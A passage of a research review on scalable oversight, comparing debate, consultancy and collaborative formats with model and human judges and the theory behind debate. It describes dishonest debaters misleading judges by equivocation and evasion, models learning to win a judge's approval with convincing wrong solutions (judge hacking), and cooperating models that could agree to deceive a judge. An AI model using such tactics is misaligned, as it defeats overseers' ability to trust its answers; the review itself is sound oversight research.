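This answers the objection about the metric. The same cases succeed on every measure, although macro-F1 makes some gains look larger. In mathematics, the larger Qwen pair gained 15.5 points of macro-F1 but only 2.5 points of accuracy. For the same pair on code, the error counts imply that J rose from about 0.34 to 0.62, a large improvement in signal quality. (The reply's example of Opus 4.5 always agreeing with the consultant is wrong, since the paper's counts imply that Opus rejected about one solution in seven.) The table still uses consultancy as the baseline, so it doesn't change the weaker results against solution-only judging.

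Michael's other objection was that a critic free to agree is not an adversary. He called the format "a scaffolded grader", meaning a set of prompts that helps a model grade, and argued that research on oversight should test the adversarial case. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format is collaborative, and described rewards that might make it work in training. When the proposer and critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong, and neither gains if they are right. They hope to train models on both this version and a strictly competitive one.

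I think Michael is right about what the experiments can show. They are good evidence that a second opinion from a stronger, cooperative model can improve a weaker judge's verdicts. They provide little evidence about a model that is trying to deceive the judge, because a critic copied from that model might approve its wrong answers on purpose. A forced opponent would attack every wrong answer, including those the Opus critic let through. But it would also have to attack every correct answer, and the judge would need to recognise which attacks fail.

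Whether open conflict helps may depend on how capable the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 work through their disagreement step by step. The collaborative format did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger ones. The paper's explanation is that weak judges find it easier to verify an agreed answer than to decide between two sophisticated arguments. If that is right, it is a reason to prefer cooperation when the judge is much weaker than the models, provided the models don't agree on a wrong answer.

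## How the judge's strength and training change the result

Kenton and colleagues found that changing the judge's prompt made no consistent difference, and they thought training the judge was more promising. In *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, Charlie George (2024) tried training the judge on closed tasks and found gains over a judge without debates.

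### Training a judge on 500 debates

George used MMLU-Pro, a collection of ten-option questions at roughly high-school level in subjects such as chemistry, law and history. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible of the nine wrong answers, and two copies of GPT-4o then debated that answer against the correct one over three turns.

George fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini on 500 debate transcripts, each paired with the correct answer. For comparison, George also fine-tuned "blind" judges on the same questions and answers without the debates. This is a better baseline than a model that hasn't been fine-tuned, because practice on the questions alone could improve a judge's answers.

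The table gives each judge's accuracy on 1,000 new questions. In the last column, the debaters were copies of the model George made the judge from.

| Judge | No debate | GPT-4o debaters | GPT-4o debaters, best of 4 | Debaters as strong as the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2% | 73.2% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 79.3% | 79.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | – | – | 82.9% (not significant) |

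With 1,000 questions per score, GPT-3.5's gain of 4 points is close to what chance could produce, but gains of 6 points are not. The debates brought GPT-4o mini up to the level GPT-4o reached without them, and brought GPT-3.5 a little over halfway to that level. George didn't include a consultancy comparison, so we can't tell from the results how much the opponent contributed. A judge that adopted GPT-4o's own answer might have done as well.

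The last column suggests that the two judges gained for different reasons. GPT-4o mini improved by 4.7 points after debates between copies of itself, about three quarters of its gain from GPT-4o's debates. Those copies had no more knowledge than the judge, but they wrote out their reasoning, whereas the blind judge apparently learned to answer straight away. Some of the gain may therefore come from having any reasoning to read. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from debates between copies of itself, so the debaters' greater ability probably mattered for that judge.

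George also reports several failures. Without fine-tuning, a GPT-3.5 judge reading debates scored below the blind judge, whichever models were debating. Prompting alone also failed on GPQA, which has too few questions for fine-tuning. When George trained judges on transcripts from debaters of mixed ability, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the benefit disappeared. George guesses that these judges learned to ignore the debates, which would be sensible if many of the arguments were poor.

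The trained GPT-3.5 judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher Elo ratings, as Khan and colleagues had found on the reading task. A reader of the post suggested that the judge might be less accurate with weaker debaters only because their transcripts differed more from the GPT-4o debates it was trained on. George replied that an untrained judge gives the debaters about the same ratings, and expected a similar pattern if each debater had a judge trained on its own transcripts.

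The ratings measure persuasiveness, so the first part of this reply doesn't explain the trend in accuracy. The equal-strength results are more helpful. The post seems to imply that the GPT-3.5 judge in that condition had trained on GPT-3.5 debates. If so, the transcripts it judged were similar to those it had trained on, and it still gained only 0.6 points.

The experiment comes close to testing whether judges lack practice. The training transcripts did not cover the test questions, so the judges must have learned something general about reading debates. But as George notes, the debaters may have argued weakly for false answers, and the judges may have learned to recognise weak effort rather than to assess arguments. A judge could learn to do that from 500 examples, and the skill would be useless against a debater who argued hard for a false answer. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian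 Michael calls these results very preliminary and says the field needs more evidence.

### Letting the models settle their disagreement

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* changes what the stronger models do rather than training the judge. Two models that have answered a question differently read each other's reasoning, list the points where they disagree, and say which of them has the stronger argument on each. Each model then keeps its answer or adopts the other one. They have up to five turns to agree, after which the judge gives a verdict. In the debates used for comparison, both models must defend their original answers for five rounds.

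In one question, the debaters had to find the correct intermediate result in making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6 and offered 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, which leaves out a 7 and never uses a 6. After reading each other's reasoning, each model switched to the other's answer. They switched back in the next turn and agreed in the third on 3/7, which the judge, GPT-4o mini, approved.

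The judges in this study saw the question, every answer option and the models' reasoning, and there was no source text to hide from them. The questions came from three expert-level sets, GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers kept 620 cases in which the two models disagreed and exactly one was right.

This selection makes the scores easy to misread. The table gives averages over two pairs of models, three sets of questions and two judges (GPT-4o mini and the small open model Gemma-3-4B).

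| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading two independent sets of arguments | 57.0% |
| Judge after collaborative discussion | 62.1% |
| Always taking the answer of the more accurate model | 64.6% |

The 30-point gain in the judge's accuracy may not all come from the debate, because the judge alone had to choose from all the options, while the debate narrowed the choice to two answers, one of them correct. Guessing between those two would score 50%. Independent arguments, with no exchange between the debaters, beat debate in eight of the 12 combinations of models, questions and judge, so the rebuttals may have done harm.

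Judges scored slightly lower after collaborative discussions than they would have by always trusting the more accurate model, but in practice nobody would know in advance which model that was. The researchers also tested samples in which each model was right about half the time. On the GPQA and SuperGPQA samples, judges scored 60% to 77% after collaborative discussions, well above the 50% from always trusting either model. On Humanity's Last Exam they scored 34% to 52%, so on the hardest questions the models often agreed on the wrong answer.

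The judge, GPT-4o mini, contributed very little to these results. The models nearly always agreed, and when they did, it accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The study assumes the models are trying to find the truth, and two models that agreed to deceive this judge would almost always succeed.

Collaboration beat debate with the weakest judges but not with stronger ones. If the judge hardly influences the outcome of a collaborative discussion, this difference mostly reflects how well each judge handles a debate, and it suggests that weak judges handle debates badly.

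The ranking of the judges is unreliable because the researchers based it on unaided scores on each set of questions, and some of those scores were no better than guessing. The GPQA comparison had only one pair of models, and Gemma-3-4B ranked above GPT-4o mini because it got two more questions right out of 126. After debates on the same questions, Gemma scored 50.0% and GPT-4o mini 63.9%. When questions are so hard that every judge is guessing, unaided scores no longer show which judge is better at following an argument.

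### A formula for the gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested many more combinations of strong and weak models. It treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it. In the debate game, the judge wins by picking the correct answer. Thirteen models took part, from Llama 3.2 3B to the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT.

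Each model has one Elo rating as a judge, E_J, and another as a debater, E_D. The researchers fitted them to the observed results much as Kenton and colleagues did, but with the judge as one of the players:

P(judge is right) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_D − E_J)/400))

If the two ratings are equal, the judge is right half of the time, as it would be by guessing.

Engels and colleagues then relate these ratings to general ability, *g*. They measure *g* by a model's score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Their curve has three parts:

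- E = E_low, when g is below g₁
- E = E_low + α(g − g₁), when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E_high, when g is above g₂

A model with general ability below g₁ is too weak to play the game at all, and above g₂ extra ability no longer helps. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, whatever their general ability. Between g₁ and g₂, a model gains α rating points in the game for each extra point of general ability. The researchers first checked the curve on a simple counting game and found all three parts. For the oversight games, they used a simpler curve wherever the data didn't justify the full one.

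In debate, models with greater general ability had higher ratings as judges but about the same ratings as debaters, so they didn't fool judges more often. Engels and colleagues regard this as promising for oversight.

The paper's appendix describes a judge who can't see the article the debaters are using, but this applies to only two of the four question sets. The main result comes from TruthfulQA, which has no article, and the PrOntoQA logic puzzles gave a similar pattern. On questions about Wikipedia articles, which the judge couldn't see, both lines were mostly flat.

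So the main finding concerns judges who see everything, but it is little evidence about whether debate helps them, because the study has no baseline in which the judge answers directly. More capable models probably know more of the answers to TruthfulQA, so judges that ignored the speeches could produce the same pattern, as they could in Kenton and colleagues' tournament. Engels and colleagues also used only 20 questions from each set. Testing many pairs of models on the same 20 questions makes the comparison more precise, but it can't show whether other questions would give the same result.

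The paper's main estimate is that debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the gap is 400 points on Chatbot Arena. With a gap that size, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. The estimates for the study's three other games, which include finding a backdoor hidden in code, are between 9% and 14%.

These numbers are extrapolations, since the most and least capable models in the study were only 274 points apart. They also apply to a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, and the researchers chose the number of steps with the best predicted result.

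Debate's lead over the other games also means little because, as Engels and colleagues point out, a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games. In their summary for general readers, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, they write that the chance of success falls to nearly zero at a gap of about 1,000 points. That can't be true of debate, whose curve in the paper levels off near 50%.

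By the formula, if E_D is the same for every debater, the judge's chance of being right depends only on E_J. Its own ability would then matter, but the judge would do as well against a much stronger debater as against an equal.

### Separating the judge's ability from the gap

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tests the same distinction for judges that grade solutions during training, without an opposing debater to help them. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics. The reward was a fixed judge's confidence that the solution was correct. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the answer key.

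A model trained this way can learn to exploit the judge's errors to win approval, which is known as judge hacking. Wang measured how often each judge accepted wrong solutions before training and late in training, and set each acceptance threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct solutions. The table shows six of the 12 combinations, with the judge's AUC, which measures how well it initially scored correct solutions above wrong ones.

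| Judge | Size of model in training | Judge's initial AUC | Wrong solutions accepted before training | Wrong solutions accepted in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 36% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 22% | 54% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 55% | 99% |

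The solutions became more convincing without becoming more accurate. In one solution that the 7B judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points at any stage in any combination. With the 1.5B judge, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. Rewarding the larger model for answers that were actually correct raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so the training method could work for that model with a reliable reward. The smaller model made no clear gain even with that reward.

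To separate the two explanations, Wang compared a 3B judge paired with a 0.5B model in training and a 7B judge paired with a 1.5B model. The 3B judge was weaker but had a larger lead over its model. If the size of the lead determined how quickly a judge came to accept wrong solutions, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long as the 7B judge. Instead, its rate of accepting wrong solutions had risen halfway from its starting level to 100% after about 26 training steps, compared with about 90 for the 7B judge.

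Across all 12 combinations, the extent of judge hacking correlated at −0.69 with the judge's initial AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and at −0.30 with the gap (−0.80 to 0.34). Wang cautions that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two statistically. A judge's size also did not reliably predict its resistance to hacking. With the 0.5B model, judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters went 37%, 67% or 85% of the way to accepting every wrong solution, depending on the model family.

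In 11 of the 12 combinations, the judge was at least as large as the model it graded, whereas in scalable oversight the judge is the weaker one. The one smaller judge, Qwen3 0.6B, solved the problems about as well as the model it graded. The study is therefore good evidence that an advantage over the model being trained doesn't protect a poor judge, but it hardly tests what happens when the judge is clearly weaker than the model.

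### Whether one threshold fits the results

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the capability gap between debaters and judge is moderate, and Kenton and colleagues' interpretation of their results implied the same. But no single range of gaps fits all the experiments.

George's results are the clearest evidence against the idea that a judge needs a fixed level of general ability to benefit from debate. An untrained GPT-3.5 judge did not benefit from debates on closed questions, but the same model gained 4 to 6 points after fine-tuning on 500 transcripts, which can hardly have taught it much chemistry or law. The result also depends on the debaters. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, debate beat consultancy in three of five pairs of models. These were the pairs in which the critic was better than the judge at classifying solutions and the judge checked the critic's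 claims instead of summarising them. The same judge could meet those conditions with one critic but not with another.

A stronger judge does not always get more out of a longer debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an extra turn of debate helped a deliberately weakened judge during training but gave no advantage with the standard one. In the collaborative study, by contrast, the weakest judges coped worst with debate.

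Studies disagree partly because they measure a judge's strength differently, using solo accuracy, votes on a chatbot site or the number of parameters. None of these shows how often debate corrects a judge's wrong answers or overturns its right ones, and both rates also depend on the debaters and the questions. Engels and colleagues' grid of judges and debaters would be a good way to measure these rates if each judge also answered alone and the test used far more than 20 questions.

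## Human judges facing arguments beyond their expertise

Nearly all the judges in the experiments so far were models. There is less evidence from human judges on closed tasks. The earliest comes from late 2019, when a team at OpenAI ran debates between people who understood physics in front of judges who didn't.

### The physics debates at OpenAI

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues used expert debaters to stand in for highly capable models. Their 2020 account, *Writeup*, compares the problem to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy or wrong answers that the layperson can't detect.

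The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but a firm grasp of the concepts. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight.) The judge knew the whole problem, so the task was closed. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a clearly worse one.

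The target was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team had first planned to have workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read transcripts, and to compare their accuracy with two baselines. One was their accuracy before seeing any arguments, and the other was their accuracy after a single explanation of either the right or the wrong option. These baselines resemble direct answering and consultancy. But the workers tended to rush, so the team switched to able, motivated judges who could question the debaters. Debates still didn't work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on one. The team then stopped looking for a statistically significant edge and wanted honesty to have an advantage that everyone involved would notice, which is also much quicker to measure.

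The early debates were free-form, and the honest debaters often couldn't keep the discussion on the flaw in the other side's argument. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or replied with their own, until the judge lost track of which objections were still unanswered. Sometimes they broke the problem down misleadingly, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer.

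The team responded with stricter rules. In each round, each side makes an argument of two to four claims, then raises objections to the other side's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the only subject of the next round. The last round should be about something small and specific, and whoever wins it wins the debate. Both sides move simultaneously and both must build a case, so the honest debater isn't limited to attacking a dishonest opponent's argument.

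Narrowing the dispute made ambiguity a bigger problem. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but this doesn't cause a spill. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would cause a spill, but the displacement doesn't change. The dishonest side switched between the meanings to defend whichever step was under attack, and the honest side couldn't reliably explain the switch within the 250-character limit on arguments.

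Cross-examination was meant to prevent this. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from the moment it made a claim, before it knew which step would be attacked. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest side claims that there are nine primes up to 20, although there are eight. It supports this by claiming that there are five up to 10, including two "between 5 and 10". There are two only if the range includes 5, but then the total of five counts 5 twice. The honest side asks the earlier copy whether "between" includes 5, and attacks whichever step the answer makes false. Human debaters can't be copied, so the team instead went back and replayed the debate when a debater seemed to have changed an answer to suit the moment.

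Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they reported no accuracy figures, so it is unknown whether judges came close to 90%. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Barnes said "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work. The work is more useful as a record of how people mislead a judge who can see the whole problem.

Barnes also doubted that more careful reading would solve the problem. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a judge who doesn't understand the subject can't tell which claim to examine. The debaters do know, so Barnes suggested letting them choose the claim, for a small penalty. An honest debater makes up for the penalty by reaching a real mistake, while a dishonest one keeps being penalized. The rules did not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater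 can locate. Barnes and Christiano took up that problem later in 2020, in *Debate update*.

### People judging Claude Opus 4.5

Carro and colleagues ran the kind of statistical comparison that the OpenAI team had abandoned. They recruited about 690 people through Prolific, a site for finding research participants, to judge Claude Opus 4.5's debates and consultancies on ten unfamiliar topics, such as quantum computers and images of black holes.

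Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two narrower statements on the same topic, before and again after three rounds of debate or consultancy.

The researchers kept 507 judgments across five conditions, so the main comparison includes far fewer people. The table's counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

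| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Wrong answers corrected | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right answers overturned | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence | 58 before, 68 after | 57 before, 73 after |

Consultants corrected at least as large a share of wrong answers as debates did, but they also talked people out of nearly half of their right answers, while debates overturned only about a tenth. The opponent therefore helped mainly by protecting people who were already right. Consultancy also raised confidence more than debate did, although it didn't improve accuracy.

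The gain from debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028, after a correction for the number of tests), but accuracy before the debates was below the 50% expected from guessing. With 92 people, the final 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing. Some of the gain could have come from people guessing again. But if the 23 people who changed their answers had done so at random, about 13 or 14 would have moved from wrong to right, and 19 did. The debates probably conveyed something, though much less than the OpenAI team had hoped.

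The debate group also finished only 9 points ahead of the consultancy group, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. The change within each group is better evidence for debate.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned to a related question. After a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, for example, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Among 89 people, accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the related one, which was not significantly above chance. The researchers suggest that the benefit carries over, because people did about as well as those who answered the question under debate. But the margin of error on that comparison is about ±14 points, so the result is also compatible with no carry-over.

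Combining several people's verdicts improved accuracy. The researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took a majority vote, which was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. These gains are roughly what voting should achieve, since three independent judges who are each right 58% of the time will have a correct majority about 62% of the time. Letting people discuss the debate made them more confident but no more accurate.

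### Whether people and models differ

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the results for judges without assigned beliefs show why the comparison is difficult.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 (significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 (significant) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 |
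| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 (significant) |

People started at least 31 points below every model in the table, which gave them more room to improve. The paper's detailed results for Claude Sonnet 4 can be used to estimate how much this matters. Debate overturned 17 of the model's 162 right answers (10%), almost exactly the same rate as for people, and corrected 5 of its 28 wrong answers (18%), about half the rate for people.

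By the headroom formula, people would have lost almost 4 points if they had kept their own rates but started at Sonnet's 85%, and Sonnet would have gained about 6 if it had kept its rates but started at people's 41%. The different starting points are therefore enough to explain why people gained and Sonnet lost. People may still be better at recognising their mistakes, but this is hard to judge because Sonnet made only 28 mistakes, probably on harder questions.

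Some models also gained when they started near 50%. In the experiments with assigned beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. Both gains were significant, and the two models finished slightly above people. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, like Claude Sonnet 4, hardly changed. These results show that the title's claim about models is too broad. They don't prove that models and people respond alike, because assigned beliefs are a weak test.

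The claim fits the small open models better. All three became less accurate after debates, though only Gemma's loss was significant. Gemma did so much worse than Sonnet that its starting point can't be the only reason.

Voting did not help panels of models as it had helped people. With three or seven judges, neither majority votes nor confidence-weighted votes improved significantly after the debate. Discussion made panels of identical models slightly less accurate, apparently because judges in the minority gave in to the majority. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 26% of minority judges told to hold the true belief gave up the right answer, while 18% of those told to hold the false belief adopted it. In panels that mixed models, minority judges told to hold the false belief were the more likely to switch, and discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven from 58% to 64%.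 The judges in these panels also had different personas, so the benefit may not come from mixing models.

Claude Sonnet 4 was still 21 points more accurate after a harmful debate than people were after a helpful one, which matters for anyone choosing a supervisor for these questions. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge missing information, and less when the judge has to revise a belief.

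The human result resembles the reading experiments, although the debaters had no hidden text. In the debate about supersonic policy, the honest side pointed out that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976. Anyone who remembered Concorde, or believed the debater, could settle the question without following a chain of reasoning. Each debater also had to keep to a general true or false belief. This made the dishonest side easier to refute, because it had to deny that working supersonic airliners existed.

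Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the simple structure of their questions limits what the results can show about tasks that need many steps of reasoning. The study is fair evidence that two models arguing opposite sides can inform people about unfamiliar facts, but not that people can judge an argument they couldn't have made themselves.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

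A person supervising a model usually knows the model's answer, and that the model is usually right. Judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments didn't know which side matched Claude's own answer. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied the more realistic case, in which judges do know this. It started with an early trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with an unreliable assistant did better than either the assistant or people working alone.

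Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the assistant had helped. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts for the exam questions, they found that people who got the right answer averaged 4.5 messages to the assistant, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer on the rest. Another possible explanation is that people talk longer about harder questions. The pattern was absent from the trial's reading questions, which were about stories that people had no time to finish, so they could rarely have known the answers themselves.

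A simple formula shows why this habit works at first and then fails. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share *q* of the questions, and the model is right on a share *t* of those same questions. Compared with always accepting the model's answer, the habit improves accuracy by

gain = q(1 − t)

If the person knows 40% of the answers and the model gets 70% of those right, the person's corrections raise the combined score 12 percentage points above the model's own. If a better model gets 98% of them right, the gain is less than 1 point. On the other 60% of the questions, the person accepts all of either model's mistakes. The combined score can therefore look impressive even though the person catches errors only on questions they could already answer.

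To make the habit less useful, Recchia and colleagues chose specialised questions about law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, describes a first experiment with 192 people. Each answered four two-option questions before and after chatting with GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Before the chat, half the participants also read a short argument for each option, which amounts to a one-turn debate.

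| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
| People after chatting with the model | 69% |
| People after reading both arguments and chatting | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

Neither group beat the model, and the two groups did not differ significantly. But people who had read both arguments did better on the questions that the model had got wrong. Kenton and colleagues found the same with model judges in open debate, but those judges also rejected more correct answers. Recchia and colleagues did not see that increase. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs to be replicated.

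Each participant faced one question on which the model had initially been wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat. In 40, the participant had found a contradiction in the model's replies, pieced together the answer from several of them, or both. Looking for contradictions is a sensible way to question a confused model, but would probably not work on one that lies consistently.

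In the main experiment, people had more time and could check the answers. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also got a list of research questions GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. The half with the list scored 73% and the other half 74%, so people would again have done about as well by accepting every answer.

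After their research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many treated the lack of contradicting evidence as support. One participant wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Some of it may have been reasonable, since people knew that the model was usually right and couldn't understand much of what they found. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts also thought that only 39% of the research questions would point a non-expert towards the right answer.

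Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should compare oversight methods with open consultancy, and say they know of no public test in which a method outperformed it with human judges and a leading model. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a possible exception. Human judges were 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy on claims about COVID-19. On claims about climate change, they were still 3.8 points more accurate after debate when the consultants argued for the side they preferred. However, these were subjects on which many people already had opinions, rather than problems they lacked the skill to solve.

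### What a test on hard reasoning would need

The 2020 physics problems are still a good model for the questions. Barnes and colleagues wanted problems that careful judges often get wrong and debaters reliably get right, with one defensible answer and no single decisive argument for it. They found these hard to collect. Several promising problems turned out to be underspecified when someone tried to argue for the wrong answer. For a question about slinky springs, videos showed what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation. Experimenters could catch some of these cases by having experts check the answers, or by trying to argue for each wrong answer before the experiment begins.

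To test whether debate helps, experimenters would first have to show judges the full problem and have them answer it alone, with as much time as the debate takes. Otherwise a gain might only reflect extra time to think. A second group should see the stronger model's answer and explanation with no opposing debater, and some of those answers must be wrong. The experimenters could then report how many mistakes the judges caught and how many right answers they rejected. They would also need debaters who can argue well for a false answer, and the abandoned code pilots at NYU lacked them.

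Presentation can also affect the results. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories they had not read. When one side used tricks such as jargon, padding or fallacies, verdicts shifted towards it by 8.6 percentage points. People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That gap is larger than the gain from debate in Carro and colleagues' study. However, the experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the stories in which the true side spoke second may have been harder. A new test should present every question in both orders.

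The number of judges needed depends on how large an effect the experimenters want to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%, they would need about 350 people in each condition if everyone judged one debate. Detecting a rise from 60% to 90%, the level the OpenAI team aimed for, would take only about 30 in each condition. With so few sessions, the experimenters could train the judges and give them an hour for each problem.

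## What theory promises a judge with less computing power

In the theory of debate, as on a closed task, the judge sees the whole question and lacks only the computing power to answer it. Theorists have proved that debaters can make up for this, but only under conditions that the experiments described so far did not meet.

### The 2018 theorem

To get a provable result, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If the question gets twice as long, the judge may need eight times as many steps, whereas an exponential method can need twice as many steps for each extra letter.

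If one model gives the judge an answer and the evidence for it, the judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions, like a completed sudoku, are easy to check once found. If two debaters play optimally, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

One such problem is whether the first player can force a win at Go when the number of turns is limited. The first player can do so if they have a move such that, whatever the opponent replies, they have another good move, and so on until they win on points. In the debate, Alice claims that the first player can force a win and makes that player's moves, while Bob makes the replies. Alice can answer everything Bob tries if her claim is true, but Bob has a reply that defeats her if it is false. The judge only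 has to check that the moves are legal and count the score. Most of the proof rests on the fact that every problem in PSPACE has this alternating form.

Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy because they don't expect trained models to play optimally on all these problems. The theorem gives them hope that the judge's limits need not hold the system back.

### Halving a dispute twenty times

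Suppose the judge has a ledger of 1,048,576 transactions and wants to know the final balance. Adding them up at one per second would take 12 days. Alice says the final balance is £9,140, and Bob says she is wrong.

Alice must now state the balance halfway through, after 524,288 transactions. If Bob thinks this figure is wrong too, the dispute moves to the first half of the ledger, and if he accepts it, the dispute moves to the second half. Either way, they agree on the balance at the start of the disputed stretch and disagree about the balance at the end. Alice then states the balance in the middle of that stretch, and Bob again accepts or disputes it.

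After 20 halvings, one transaction is left. Both sides agree that the balance before it was £412, and the ledger shows a payment of £30. Alice says this leaves £392. The judge subtracts, gets £382 and rules for Bob.

A lying Alice can't avoid this by choosing her figures cleverly. If a stretch starts with a correct balance and ends with a false one, at least one half must contain an error, whatever balance she gives for the midpoint. If all her figures are correct, Bob can only choose stretches without an error, and he loses at the last step.

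Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting the primes below a very large number. Alice gives the count for the whole range and for half of it, and Bob says which half is wrong. They repeat this on the disputed half until only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

The method needs a question that splits into parts with definite answers. A ledger has one correct balance after each transaction, but a dispute over which of two treatments is better has no obvious halfway result. Irving and colleagues say the method works only for deterministic processes. If a step involves chance, there may be no single correct halfway result.

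The honest side must also be able to find the error. Bob can add up the ledger in a fraction of a second on a computer. But counting primes with about 300 digits would take around 2⁵⁰⁰ steps with the best method that Irving and colleagues cite, far more than any computer could perform. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't address this problem.

Finally, the judge must be reliable on whichever step comes last. Suppose the judge gets payments and deposits right but always misreads refunds, which make up 1% of the ledger. This judge is 99% accurate on a random transaction, but that average is misleading because Alice can choose to put her false figure at a refund. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that formal work on debate avoids this issue by treating human judgments as correct by definition, but real judges can get a check wrong.

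### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

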